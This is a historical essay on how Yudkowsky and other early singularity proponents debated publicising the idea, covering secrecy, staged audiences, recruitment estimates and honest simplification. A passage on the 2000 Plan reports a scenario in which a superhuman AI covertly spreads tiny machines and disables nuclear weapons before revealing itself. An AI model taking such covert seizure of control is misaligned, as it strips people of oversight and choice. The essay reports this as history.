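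The answers differed on whether the singularity was inevitable. One subscriber called it "totally inevitable", though perhaps for some other species. Jason Spencer accepted that for the universe as a whole but doubted it for Earth. Yudkowsky called it "Absolutely contingent", because self-replicating nanomachines might eat the planet first, but added that if anyone survived, a singularity would eventually occur. Burkhead said that if it was going to happen anyway, he would rather spend his time and money on things he could affect.

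Clemmensen replied that the singularity was inevitable but its timing was not fixed. If it came earlier, it would save people who would otherwise die before it, and it might arrive before a war, a plague or a comet could prevent it. Finally, people might be able to influence its course. He doubted this, but thought that if there were good and bad singularities and people could affect which one they got, doing so would be "the last and most important job for humanity".

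This is a good answer to Burkhead, who was asking about effort in general, but it is a weaker argument for popularisation. Telling the public might bring the date forward by attracting help, or delay it by attracting opposition. Only the last of Clemmensen's reasons clearly makes the public's state of mind important, and he doubted that one.

The claim that the singularity is inevitable also fits poorly with Sullivan's warning. If nobody can stop the singularity, a frightened public could at most delay it or make it worse. Someone who wanted to keep quiet would have trouble both fearing the public and regarding it as irrelevant. Yudkowsky (2000) avoided the problem in *The Singularitarian Principles* by denying that the singularity is inevitable. He defined destiny as anything fated to happen regardless of what people do, and he did not count the singularity as destiny.

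### A small private team

Someone who rejected inevitability could still think that the public had no part to play if a few people could bring about the singularity themselves, especially if they could do it quickly. In August 1999 a subscriber, Eugene Leitl, described the approach to the singularity as a sea of turmoil that people might not survive. Yudkowsky disagreed. Given a worldwide computer network, some code for a self-improving AI and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, he wrote, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". He added, "Or at least that's the idea." A few months later, in the *Principles*, he imagined a singularity that happened in public and took longer than milliseconds. Everyone who took it seriously would try to affect it, and the result would be "a madhouse". He was explaining why he needed a definition of "Singularitarian", not arguing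 for secrecy, but a reader could easily conclude that fewer believers would be better.

The restricted Singularitarian list of April 1999 seems to put this reasoning into practice. Yudkowsky excluded debate about the singularity itself and did not want to teach beginners about the technology. Members had to have "time, brains, influence, or money", and because the movement had more brains than money, he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

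He said he wanted the restriction to keep out "enthusiastic idiots" who would drive away the useful members, and to let people discuss business ideas or their incomes without making them public. These reasons had little to do with public panic, although the charter did welcome any topic too sensitive for public discussion. Members could also use the closed list to discuss publicity. Among the first things he planned to post was data on how the average internet user reacted to the singularity, and he hoped that researchers and popularisers would learn from one another how to give the public accurate information. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, also considered sending the Extropians a weekly summary, without names or proprietary ideas.

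Yudkowsky's plans for building the AI had more effect on how many outsiders he needed. In the original *Plan to Singularity*, he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he proposed to publish the core design as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, and let an industry grow up around it, as one had around Linux. The first products would be modest tools that helped programmers find errors and write software. Firms would adopt them to save money, volunteers would improve them, and the improvements would feed back into the work on a self-improving AI. The plan needed many programmers, but most of them would not have to believe in a singularity.

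After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the *Plan* saying that much of it was obsolete. The institute did not currently intend to use open-source development, and a private research team would design the AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of the problem, which might allow the project to succeed with fewer resources. If the problem turned out to be harder, the old plan would still be a valid fallback.

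According to Yudkowsky, the July 2000 change was not an attempt to hide. Hiding was part of the reason for an earlier change, when he dropped a plan to run the final program across the internet, largely because the public or a government might oppose it. Still, having a private team removed much of the practical need for a large following. The team needed money, but Yudkowsky expected most of it to come from a few Silicon Valley millionaires and was not counting on small donations from the middle class.

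Robin Hanson had already made the best reply to this argument in September 1998, when he questioned how fast progress would be. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computer hardware improved, and he doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the time to the next improvement. If more minds do not speed up progress in proportion, a project might not finish suddenly, and the public would have plenty of time to notice and object. Yudkowsky replied that his well-known calculation of ever shorter doublings was an illustration and "does not describe a plausible situation". He wrote that he believed in the singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it". Given a computer as powerful as a brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within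 five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

The real Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Within about two years, Yudkowsky's estimate of the workforce had gone from a national crash programme to a whole industry, and then to a private team. He had reasons for changing his mind, but anyone deciding whether the public mattered was relying on an estimate that kept changing.

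### An unfinished idea

Hanson's criticism came from the most organised attempt in those years to test the idea. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people discussing the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point for long. He invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge responded. From 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wished to join argued about it on the Extropians list.

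Within a week Hanson complained that many people preferred to discuss their own idea of the singularity. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and once it existed, progress would become harder to understand than ever before. He left open what would follow, but if he had to bet, he thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff in networks of many small processors. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complex software.

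Hanson replied half an hour later, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's theory was definite enough to hold people's attention. Now it seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend those opinions.

The selected posts by Finney and colleagues show how much else proponents disagreed about. Vinge had held that ordinary people could not understand what came after the singularity. Hal Finney answered that even a butterfly has a crude model of people, since it avoids large animals, and that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. Sullivan thought that much of the singularity had already happened, because companies and markets could build things, such as a Boeing 747, that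 no single person fully understands. Michael Lorrey thought it would never happen, because it was a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, ending with "And they are still debating," in which the singularity appears to each man in the terms of his own profession.

The debate is good evidence for anyone who thought the public should wait for a better theory, though Hanson did not say this himself and put the invited comments and 15 selected posts on the web. After two weeks with the idea's best-known advocate, the participants still disagreed about what "singularity" meant, how fast the change would be and whether anyone could foresee its results. A populariser would have had to choose an answer to each question or leave the question out.

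Yudkowsky thought that such differences would hardly matter to outsiders. In June 1999 he told the Extropians that he and Hanson stood at opposite ends of the list's spectrum, but that to the average person they were arguing over who dots the i and who crosses the t. The two men probably did sound alike to outsiders, but their differences mattered more for what a listener should do. People who expect change at the pace of earlier economic revolutions can retrain or vote, but they would have no time for either if the singularity took an hour.

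He also had a more modest defence of publishing early. In the *Plan* he claimed only that publishing it would "prove better than not publishing it", not that it was perfect or authoritative. Vinge had some sympathy with this. During the 1998 debate he quoted with approval a subscriber who said that if he had waited to polish his message, nobody would ever have seen it, and Vinge admitted to being "near-frozen by the compulsion to optimize" himself. The defence works well for a mailing list, where critics answer within hours, but less well for a book for the general public, which may go uncorrected for years.

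Ten years after Hanson's debate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave related reasons for leaving the subject alone. He had just read Kurzweil, and in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008) he explained why he did not spend his life worrying about such things. One reason was that researchers make progress by finding easier questions they would have to answer first. Another was comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work at which they are relatively most useful. Given how little anyone knew, he saw "relatively little worth saying about the Singularity", and others were already saying it well. He was happy for a few people to devote their lives to it, as a few should perhaps worry about asteroids, but their doing so left less need for everyone else to join them.

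Aaronson was discussing how researchers should spend their time, not what the public should hear, and he published his opinion openly. His argument also relied on his guess that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away, in which case waiting would do little harm. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was distant. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. Mitchell Porter, who had also taken part in Hanson's debate, accepted the division of labour but thought Aaronson might have misjudged his own place in it, and told him he still had time to change.

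Yudkowsky also thought that others weren't explaining the singularity very well. He told Aaronson's readers that Kurzweil left out certain issues, and advised them never to discuss the singularity without first distinguishing the term's three meanings.

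## The plan to choose audiences in stages

One option between explaining the singularity to everyone and keeping it among a few was to tell people in a chosen order. Yudkowsky set this out most fully in *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy for bringing about a singularity by 2010. He announced the document to the Extropians on 1 January 2000 in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The single-file version was 403 kilobytes, about the length of a book, and roughly a tenth of it dealt with publicity.

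Yudkowsky wanted publicity to increase support for the movement without creating opponents. No group yet opposed what he hoped to do in the near future. But he thought almost anything the movement published would affect several of its aims at once, which made the publicity timetable harder to draw up than any other in the plan. "Under the circumstances," he wrote, "I say we wing it." The stages he described were therefore provisional.

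### Recruits, then Silicon Valley, then everyone else

The movement first needed founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers" to get the work started. When Yudkowsky wrote this, the Singularity Institute did not exist and he knew of three possible part-time volunteers. He guessed that the project would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for three years. He was extremely reluctant to run the organisation himself, and asked any reader with the necessary charisma and planning ability to "give me a ring".

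To find these people, he proposed writing for Slashdot, a technology news site popular with programmers, the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000, and two science-fiction magazines, Analog and The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction. Their readers were already at least one step up his scale of future shock levels. He was open to other outlets because he thought any "source of eyeballs" was useful.

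The next stage was what he called the Silicon Crusade, an attempt to convert Silicon Valley "en-masse" through articles in Wired, sympathetic editors, and celebrity supporters such as Eric S. Raymond, a well-known advocate of open-source software. Yudkowsky wanted to wait until the institute could act as a reputable "front" organisation. In earlier drafts he had planned to approach important people directly, but he gave this up because most of them, to preserve their sanity, had a policy of "don't-call-us-we'll-call-you". They would help only if an article interested them enough to get in touch. He did not keep the stages strictly separate, since elsewhere in the same chapter he mentions Wired as an outlet for the early period.

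He would address the general public only when it became necessary, or when the movement had the means to fight a "public flap". If he waited until a row had started, his opponents would have the initiative. But if the project could reach a singularity without ever becoming a question of public policy, he thought "maybe we should" let it.

He feared a row because he expected a substantial fraction of people to react badly to the idea. Some would do so because it contradicted deeply held moral principles, and others because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He doubted that the United States would impose a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unless the singularity became a major public issue. He thought bans on government funding or rules requiring disclosure were more likely. Still, he could imagine laws inconvenient enough to drive the project to Australia or even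 China. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries and bearing in mind that the programmers might have to go underground and contribute anonymously.

The public was also low on the shock scale. Yudkowsky had put the average person at SL0, but he thought writers could not say much about the singularity below SL3, and he advised them not to raise readers by more than two levels at a time. He conceded that the movement might have to subject the public to a jump of three levels. Waiting would shorten the jump only if something else made people more comfortable with advanced technology.

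A bigger weakness of the timetable is that success in Silicon Valley would probably end the wait. Yudkowsky expected the mainstream press to notice sooner or later if technology enthusiasts took up the idea, so he could not control when the public would hear about it, even if he chose when to begin the crusade. If the movement had enough money by then, he wanted it to move quickly and offer the public a mild, favourable version of the idea. If a bad journalist found an exciting page before that, Yudkowsky's only suggestions were to try to have the institute established in time and to appeal to good journalists to fight the bad ones.

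### How many readers make a recruit

Yudkowsky estimated that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian. He counted as readers only people who read the piece, not everyone who bought the magazine or loaded the web page. A recruit had to be someone likely to help during the early stages, not just someone who liked the idea. He was unsure how the rate varied with shock level, but thought that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 should yield about ten times as many recruits, or one per 100 readers.

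On these figures, an article would gain 50 recruits from either 50,000 general readers or 5,000 well-chosen ones. A small science-fiction magazine could therefore be as useful to the movement as a general magazine with ten times the readership.

The comparison depends on the tenfold advantage and not on the 1,000 readers. If only one general reader in 10,000 ever helped, each article would yield five recruits and the two would still be equal. But if the advantage is smaller than ten, the smaller magazine does worse:

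| Advantage of the chosen audience | Recruits from 5,000 chosen readers | Chosen readers needed for 50 recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty times | 100 | 2,500 |
| Ten times | 50 | 5,000 |
| Five times | 25 | 10,000 |
| Twice | 10 | 25,000 |
| None | 5 | 50,000 |

The smaller outlet produces more recruits only if its advantage in recruits per reader is greater than the ratio between the two readerships. If the specialist magazine in the example had a twofold advantage, the general magazine would still bring in five times as many recruits.

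Neither figure rested on much evidence. Yudkowsky based the 1,000 on his experience with one of his websites, TMOL, which answered frequently asked questions about the meaning of life. People who found such a page in the late 1990s and read it through were not a random sample of the public, so a general magazine might need many more than 1,000 readers per recruit. And if TMOL's readers resembled Analog's, the 1,000 may already have reflected the advantage he credited to Analog.

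He also gave no estimate of how many readers would turn against the idea, although avoiding opponents was half the purpose of the strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 readers of either magazine becomes an active opponent. The general article then creates 50 opponents along with its 50 recruits, while the specialist article creates five opponents. Someone as worried about opposition as Yudkowsky might therefore prefer the smaller readership even if its advantage were well below tenfold.

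Fifty recruits would have been more than enough in number, since Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor. But he was looking for particular people, and 50 keen writers could not replace one donor with $300,000. If such donors were much rarer than other helpful readers, he might have needed a very large readership to find one.

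### Documents in three steps

Choosing a magazine sorts readers only roughly, and Yudkowsky expected web links to sort them further. He imagined people coming across a printed article about the singularity. Some would lose interest partway, some would finish it and go no further, and some would look for more on the web. Of those, some would browse once and never come back, while others would develop a lasting interest. In the early years he cared most about this last group.

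He classified documents by how readers would reach them. A *first-step document* is one that people see without looking for it, such as a newspaper article, a television interview, or a web page that outsiders link to. Most of its audience will never have heard of the singularity. A *second-step document* is a website that the first-step material recommends, so its readers have chosen to learn more. All other websites about the singularity are *third-step documents*, for established believers and people who have kept following links.

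Yudkowsky meant to turn his page on the meaning of life into a first-step document. His essay *Staring Into the Singularity* would be a second-step document. The third-step documents would include the *Plan* itself, a long paper on how to build an AI, and a set of guesses about life after the singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) regretted in *Singularity Analysis* that he had written it for people who knew the issues well enough to have taken a position or deliberately declined to take one. When he published the *Plan*, he had not yet rewritten his sites to fit the scheme.

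The scheme affected what a writer could say at each stage. In an introductory article for readers at SL1 or SL2, Yudkowsky would mention nanotechnology and AI but not "Powers", his word for immensely capable superhuman minds. He would say that enhanced intelligence makes the future unknowable but leave out the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. He would wait until later documents to mention that a Singularitarian group existed. He wanted every article to present the singularity as an altruistic quest, partly to interest readers who had already heard of nanotechnology and AI, because he thought other authors on the subject were stuck in "gosh-wow mode". To keep a partial account honest, he required that its logic and emotions still hold for someone who goes on to read the rest.

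Yudkowsky was most careful about the first step because people would repeat it. A reader can follow a long argument at any shock level but will repeat only the highlights to friends, in no particular order, and reporters would do the same. He had learned "the hard way" how a carefully reasoned document looks in excerpts when a friendly writer quoted only the exciting last paragraph of his. He therefore wanted introductory articles to be harmless even when quoted in fragments. A hurried journalist would probably read nothing else, though a diligent one could follow the links and form an independent opinion.

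In *Memetics*, written the day after he announced the *Plan*, Yudkowsky (2000) reduced the plan's advice to ten mock commandments for the Extropians. One was to include web references, because writers could not cover the subject fully in 2,500 words. Another was to put caveats on the web pages and not in the article. Replying two days later, Anders Sandberg agreed that far too many transhumanists scared people away or came across as "space cadets". He also pointed out that the advice implied "the need for all of us to write these web pages". The advice works only if those pages exist and are good, and readers who don't follow the link miss the caveats.

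Yudkowsky's own next appearance in a magazine was much simpler. In March 2000 Dr. Dobb's Journal, a magazine for programmers, published his letter "The True Name of the Singularity". The magazine had defined the singularity as the rushing pace of change and the resulting failure of prediction, and Yudkowsky objected that this was not the word's historical meaning. He reposted the letter in July 2001. In the *Plan* he had exempted letters and answers to questions from most of his advice. In those he would discuss whatever the point required, and bring in the quest only if it fitted naturally.

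Links let readers decide how much to learn, and they spare anyone who is not interested. But the readers who follow them are those who react strongly, whether or not they approve. Yudkowsky expected the second-step audience to include people who were "horrified enough" to type in the address, as well as those who cared or were enjoying themselves. He also believed that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. If so, a more shocking article will send both more enthusiasts and more enemies to the advanced pages.

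### Why secrecy would not last

Yudkowsky described the circumstances that would make reaching a singularity easiest and safest. There would be rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in self-improving AI, and company directors who did not mind using AI. The owners of supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when the final program was run. Politicians would not interfere, television would not make the singularity a fad, and people hostile to technology would be worrying about something else.

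He asked whether this was possible and answered, "Probably not." It would work only if people outside the technology-loving minority never heard of the singularity, or heard of it but neither believed in it nor passed it on. He called that "a pretty fragile situation" for so powerful an idea, and so he argued that someone else would spread it if the Singularitarians did not. An appendix to the *Plan* gives a more general rule, that planners should assume at least one person in any large group will do the thing they are worried about.

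As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the 2,000 or so people in the Extropians' archive had a one in 1,000 chance of publicising the singularity to a large audience, and that they decided independently. The chance that all of them would keep quiet is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. Each new recruit would lower that chance further, so the early stages of the plan would gradually weaken the secrecy that the last stage relied on.

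By the time Yudkowsky published the *Plan*, the public stage had already begun with popular books by Broderick and Kurzweil. Yudkowsky could choose the order in which he and his allies approached people, but he could not control when other writers addressed the public.

He still thought choosing audiences might be the best use of limited resources in the short term, while the movement could control what it said and to whom. He expected every kind of idea about the singularity to circulate eventually, including the hostile ones he feared. The movement would then have to reach people first with a favourable version, prepare replies in advance, or produce ideas that spread faster than the hostile ones. He also suggested that it could "corrupt the negative memes" so that they did not lead to active opposition, though he did not explain how. Most of these later methods require a lot of publicity,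 and none relies on secrecy.

A few months earlier he had imagined a quiet ending in more detail. In *>H*, Yudkowsky (1999) gives a timetable, dated 18 October, in which the Singularity Institute announces in July 2007 that it is testing an AI. The press release is full of technical jargon, and "absolutely nobody" uses the word "Singularity". An imaginary opposition group, the Terrahuman Foundation, denounces the institute as usual, and one or two newspapers run half-hearted stories. The AI starts running on 8 January 2008, and the singularity has happened by two o'clock that afternoon, with "No time to panic". Even in this fantasy the institute has organised enemies and has not kept its work on AI secret. He was counting on the public being too bored to take notice, because the debate "has gotten stale over the last five years".

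The *Plan* also called for a much shorter period of secrecy at the end. On 3 January 2000 a subscriber, John Grigg, congratulated Yudkowsky and quoted a passage about the hours after the AI succeeds. In it, Yudkowsky admitted that keeping the singularity quiet "might prove a challenge", but he thought it possible with a superhuman mind's help. Tiny machines would spread around the world, and the singularity would be revealed only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Grigg remarked that taking control of things "may upset the powers that be!" This stage didn't depend on how many people had read about the singularity in a magazine, but anyone who had read the *Plan*, which Yudkowsky had put on the web, would know to expect it.

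In practice Yudkowsky was not very strict about keeping the subject out of the general press. In February 2000 the Extropians discussed a newspaper article about the singularity, apparently written by one of them, Chris Watkins. Broderick seems to have thought that some of it resembled his own work. Yudkowsky defended Watkins, called it a nice article and said that "we need more of them", especially from people who read the list. Newspapers reach many people besides programmers and science-fiction readers, so his remark fits the *Plan*'s willingness to use any source of readers better than it fits the delay in approaching the public.

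### After the institute

The *Plan* soon went out of date. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and large parts of the *Plan* were marked obsolete on 1 September. In the note that replaced the open-source industry with a private team, Yudkowsky also retired the instructions for founding an institute, since it now existed.

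He did not list the publicity strategy among the obsolete parts, but a private team had little use for some of the audiences that strategy targeted. The team still needed donors and a few exceptional programmers, so the early recruiting still made sense, but there was much less reason to convert large numbers of people in Silicon Valley.

The institute also took on less publicity work than Yudkowsky had planned. In the *Plan* he had expected it to have publicity staff once it found a major sponsor, and to run outreach programmes when it could afford them. Around the start of September 2000, Natasha Vita-More, another Extropian, asked whether the new institute would do research on the coming singularity or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." On 3 September Atkins, the institute's director, added that John Smart was working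 with his website on the "other stuff", which included spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences.

Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In saying this, he did not distinguish the publicity strategy from the designs for AI, so the *Plan* is good evidence of his views in 1999 and 2000 but not of his later views.

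## Could the idea be simplified and stay true?

The proponents needed a short version of the idea whether they approached the public all at once or in stages, but they disagreed about how much a writer could leave out or smooth over before it became false. In 1996 several of them argued about this while planning an introduction for beginners. Yudkowsky later worked out a rule for simplifying honestly, which some of his own suggestions from 1996 would have broken. Then, in 2002, he argued that Kurzweil's popular version was not really about the singularity.

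### The form letter

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the browser company Netscape, had told Fortune magazine that nanotechnology might leave no reason for people to die. Some Extropians talked about introducing him to the group, but nobody did, so Yudkowsky decided to do it himself. On 28 November 1996, he offered Andreessen a six-line "Quick Intro To The Singularity" in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky 1996).

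Those six lines contain a complete forecast. Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and computers of the time at 10^12, or 100,000 times fewer. Closing that gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each. Machines then do the research, and the doublings get shorter and shorter. Starting from eighteen months, they add up to three more years, which puts the singularity in about 2025. If the estimate for the brain is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by five years.

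Yudkowsky told Andreessen that human history would end in less than thirty years, and referred him to a web page that expanded on the arguments, which he called "actually totally implausible". He explained that they were too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days however fast it doubles at first, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. He was evidently using the calculation to convey the general idea, and at least he said so in the same letter.

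Two days later, in *Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) asked the list to help plan an introduction for "the untutored". He wanted an outline that any Extropian could turn into an article or pamphlet with its own slant. His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." He meant the end of history to attract attention, the date to make the matter seem urgent, and the last four words to separate it from religious prophecy and "tired doomsday memes". His example of such a meme was the greenhouse effect.

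The outline had 15 points, and later that evening Yudkowsky gave the list his reasons for them:

| Points | Content | Yudkowsky's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Computers double in power every two "subjective years"; intelligence that amplifies itself; a definition of "singularity" | Easy arguments that catch attention; a snappy name helps an idea to spread |
| 4–6 | Whether it is a good thing; people who expect doom; people who hope to upload their minds | Readers ask first how it will affect them; a threat holds their attention, and uploading then makes the prospect attractive |
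| 7–10 | Nanotechnology: what it is, how near it is, how it replaces the economy, and how it could destroy the planet | It makes the upheaval concrete, and people notice short-term threats |
| 11–12 | Intelligence amplification and its runaway feedback | Essential but hard to convey |
| 13–15 | The end of history; the singularity as an "Interim Meaning of Life"; a summary | An idea sticks if the reader's existing ideas come to depend on it |

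Most of these reasons are about holding readers' attention or winning their approval. Yudkowsky did include the danger from nanotechnology partly because "The reader has a right to know", although he added that the threat of destroying the planet can also grab attention.

Hal Finney replied to Yudkowsky within a few hours and doubted several of the points themselves. He thought that AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s, that uploading needed breakthroughs in many fields, and that nobody could draw up an accurate timetable for nanotechnology. He added that an assembler, a machine that would build things atom by atom, was very hard to make without another assembler. He also noted that the list already used "singularity" in more than one sense. Some people meant a literally infinite rate of progress, and others meant a horizon beyond which earlier people could not understand the future.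 If it meant a horizon, he didn't see how anyone could promise that life beyond it would be more meaningful.

Yudkowsky thanked Finney but accepted none of his points, calling them "sophisticated objections" that made sense only to someone who already knew the material. That is a fair reply to Finney's remarks about definitions, which a beginner doesn't need. It doesn't answer his objection about nanotechnology, because point 8 of the outline was that nanotechnology is near. If Finney was right, beginners would learn something false from the introduction, rather than a simplified version of the truth.

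The date in the title had a similar problem. When Finney said that 2025 was very uncertain, Yudkowsky replied that the change might well come "Before the turn of the century". Another subscriber, Chris Hind, called this a good idea because many people already expected something dramatic in 2000, and tying the singularity to that year might make it more popular. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hind seems to have minded that the title would give one date while its author thought another quite possible.

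Damien Sullivan, posting this time as Twirlip of Greymist, asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted to reach the masses or sophisticated technical people. He pointed out that the doubling of computer power, which Yudkowsky considered the easiest argument to understand, was also the easiest to doubt as a way of predicting anything. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that this was memetic engineering and not philosophy. Sullivan replied that Yudkowsky was missing the point, and that the two audiences needed different memes: "Snappy memes for simple minds. Sophisticated memes for sophisticated minds." He argued that the most useful recruits were the people most likely to think about what they read, and that if they found the extension of Moore's law silly, they would trust the rest of the argument less.

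This practical argument for accuracy is a good one if the aim is to find researchers. It is weaker for Yudkowsky's stated aim, to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". Sullivan added that he had a "bias toward truth and honesty" anyway. He also worried that the beliefs of whoever triggered a singularity might affect how it treated everyone else, so he wasn't sure he'd want to spread a version like this one even if he believed it. Moore's comparison with the two Romes, six years later, relies on much the same idea.

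Michael Lorrey's reply to Yudkowsky and the others was about whether the characters in two of Vinge's stories had enhanced themselves. Yudkowsky had asked for criticism of the order and choice of points, but nobody had yet given any.

### Watson's advice

Kennita Watson, a technical writer who had stood for office several times as a Libertarian, came closest. She told Yudkowsky that she was used to presenting unpopular ideas. She thought "subjective years", meaning years as experienced by a faster mind, needed a definition, and a form letter had no room for one. She couldn't see why self-amplifying intelligence was easy to explain at point 2 but hard at points 11 and 12. She suggested starting with something familiar, such as a chip that connects to the brain and helps with arithmetic.

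Watson, an Extropian who wanted to live for ever, found other parts repellent. Even she didn't want to be uploaded, because she liked having a body. She thought that as the millennium approached, readers would confuse "History is about to end" with the placards of street-corner cranks. They might also remember only the slogan, which she feared could prompt "some nut, or some group of nuts" to try to kill everyone.

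Her advice made the outline clearer and more appealing, but not always more honest. She would have left out the danger that self-copying nanomachines might consume the planet, because "Alarmism is for missionaries". Yudkowsky, who was shouting about infecting the human race, wanted to warn readers about it.

In another message, apparently also from Watson, the critic urged Yudkowsky to talk about new beginnings instead of the end of history, and to keep quiet about uploading even if he knew that people would eventually want it. Yudkowsky accepted both suggestions. He would not mention disembodied uploading without good reason, and would say that anyone who wanted to stay in a physical body undoubtedly could. He would praise upgrading, and "nothing should be mentioned to be taken away". He called this the only practical advice he had received.

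His critic had written that people want to be at the helm, "not overrun by a juggernaut". He could think of no way round this objection "without just plain lying", but said he would try to present the idea nicely: "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination..."

The same afternoon, Yudkowsky also told a correspondent that he did not intend to put self-righteousness into the idea, even if the idea died out without it. The correspondent had thought memetic engineering was the same thing as sales and had suggested that Yudkowsky study Hitler's success. But Yudkowsky said that if people were going to become self-righteous about the singularity whatever he did, he might add a little self-righteousness himself to keep out anything worse.

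### Invariance under the whole story

By the time he wrote the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had turned these scruples into a rule. Serious journalism treats telling part of a story to make a better impression as a kind of lying. He thought this standard would have been hard to dispute before the web, but an article could now lead readers to longer documents that gave the rest of the story. He replaced the standard with "invariance under the whole story". In his mock commandments of January 2000, he phrased it as "That which you say, that thing shall be true", and required every emotion and line of thought to survive the full account.

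Under the rule, a writer may leave out details and reduce the scale of what they describe, but must keep the logic and the emotions the same. A reader who goes on to read everything must not feel the introduction was a lie. The writer also may not say anything they don't believe, or appeal to an emotion they themselves wouldn't rely on.

Yudkowsky's own example was a group of people with enhanced intelligence who stay roughly human and help the world by making scientific discoveries. He would not describe this to beginners because it was not the singularity he believed in, and readers would realise that if they later learned he expected minds able to rebuild the solar system. He preferred to be vague about what form the help would take. Each reader would then imagine whatever they could accept, and would later blame their own imagination rather than think he had deceived them.

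Yudkowsky's line from 1996, "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination", is a good test. It can be vague about the powers, but "we" is a problem. Most readers will think it means that people like them acquire the powers and decide how to use them. In the *Plan*, he expected a self-improving AI to come first, so the line misleads readers about who is in charge, which is part of the story's structure. He might have answered that "we" would eventually include upgraded people, but few beginners would read it that way. "Minds greater than ours may give people powers we can't imagine" would pass the test, and it also brings back the juggernaut.

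The rule is stricter than anything Yudkowsky had proposed in 1996, but its weak point is his mistaken claim that the risks stay the same whether the writer describes a few enhanced people or superhuman minds that rebuild the solar system. The police can arrest a few enhanced people, and other people can outvote them. A reader who accepts the small version has not accepted the danger in the large one, so an author who reduces the scale may also understate the risk.

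He was more careful about the order in which readers met the good and the bad. He wanted them to feel the attraction first, so that they would be willing to accept the necessary risks. He admitted that this could be a way of leading someone "down the garden path", but he ruled out using the attraction to persuade readers that there were no risks.

A writer can also follow the rule and still mislead readers through an honest mistake. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology was near, so he could have kept point 8 of his outline without breaking the rule, and Finney's objection would still have applied.

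### Kurzweil's singularity

This was roughly how Yudkowsky came to see Kurzweil. In June 2002, answering Goertzel's defence of Kurzweil on SL4, Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil was sincere but had let the need to win arguments shape what he believed. Yudkowsky thought that Kurzweil won when an audience agreed that the singularity would happen. Admitting that people could hasten or improve it would imply that without their efforts it might come late, go wrong or not happen, so in Yudkowsky's view Kurzweil treated any call for action as a weakness in his argument.

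Yudkowsky thought the same pressure explained Kurzweil's views on how to build AI. It was easier to persuade people that engineers could copy the brain region by region than that anyone would come to understand intelligence. A more accurate position was that copying the brain shows AI is possible, but a theory of intelligence might produce it sooner. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody heard this position because it was "too complex for Kurzweil to explain on television".

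Yudkowsky's main charge was that Kurzweil's singularity was only "the ordinary progress of technology", in which industry produces superhuman AI like any other product and then continues at the same pace. As evidence, he cited a Foresight Institute meeting where he had asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil said such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law "to remain on course".

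Yudkowsky also cited the SCIFI.COM chat on the evening of 11 June, in which Vinge and Kurzweil took questions. Kurzweil had dated superhuman AI to 2029 but said that technology would not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until much later. Yudkowsky gave the later date as 2040 and called the gap bizarre. Kurzweil had said the mid-2040s, which makes the gap wider. But Yudkowsky had asked about the gap during the chat, and he left Kurzweil's answer out of his message four days later. Kurzweil had said that one machine able to pass for human would not change everything immediately. People would still have to build many more, the machines would have to develop into true superintelligences, and all this would have to combine with nanotechnology and mature.

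That is a coherent position, though someone who expects an intelligence explosion will think fifteen years is far too long. In the same chat, Vinge thought the second and third generations might follow "in a matter of weeks". Other remarks by Kurzweil support Yudkowsky's reading better than the one Yudkowsky complained about does. Kurzweil said that machines that soared past human intelligence were not the singularity but "merely" the means by which technology would keep growing exponentially.

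Kurzweil had explained the model behind this in February, when he and More published their exchange. He assumed that the computing power a given sum buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He added that the real doubling time had been shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by 2002.

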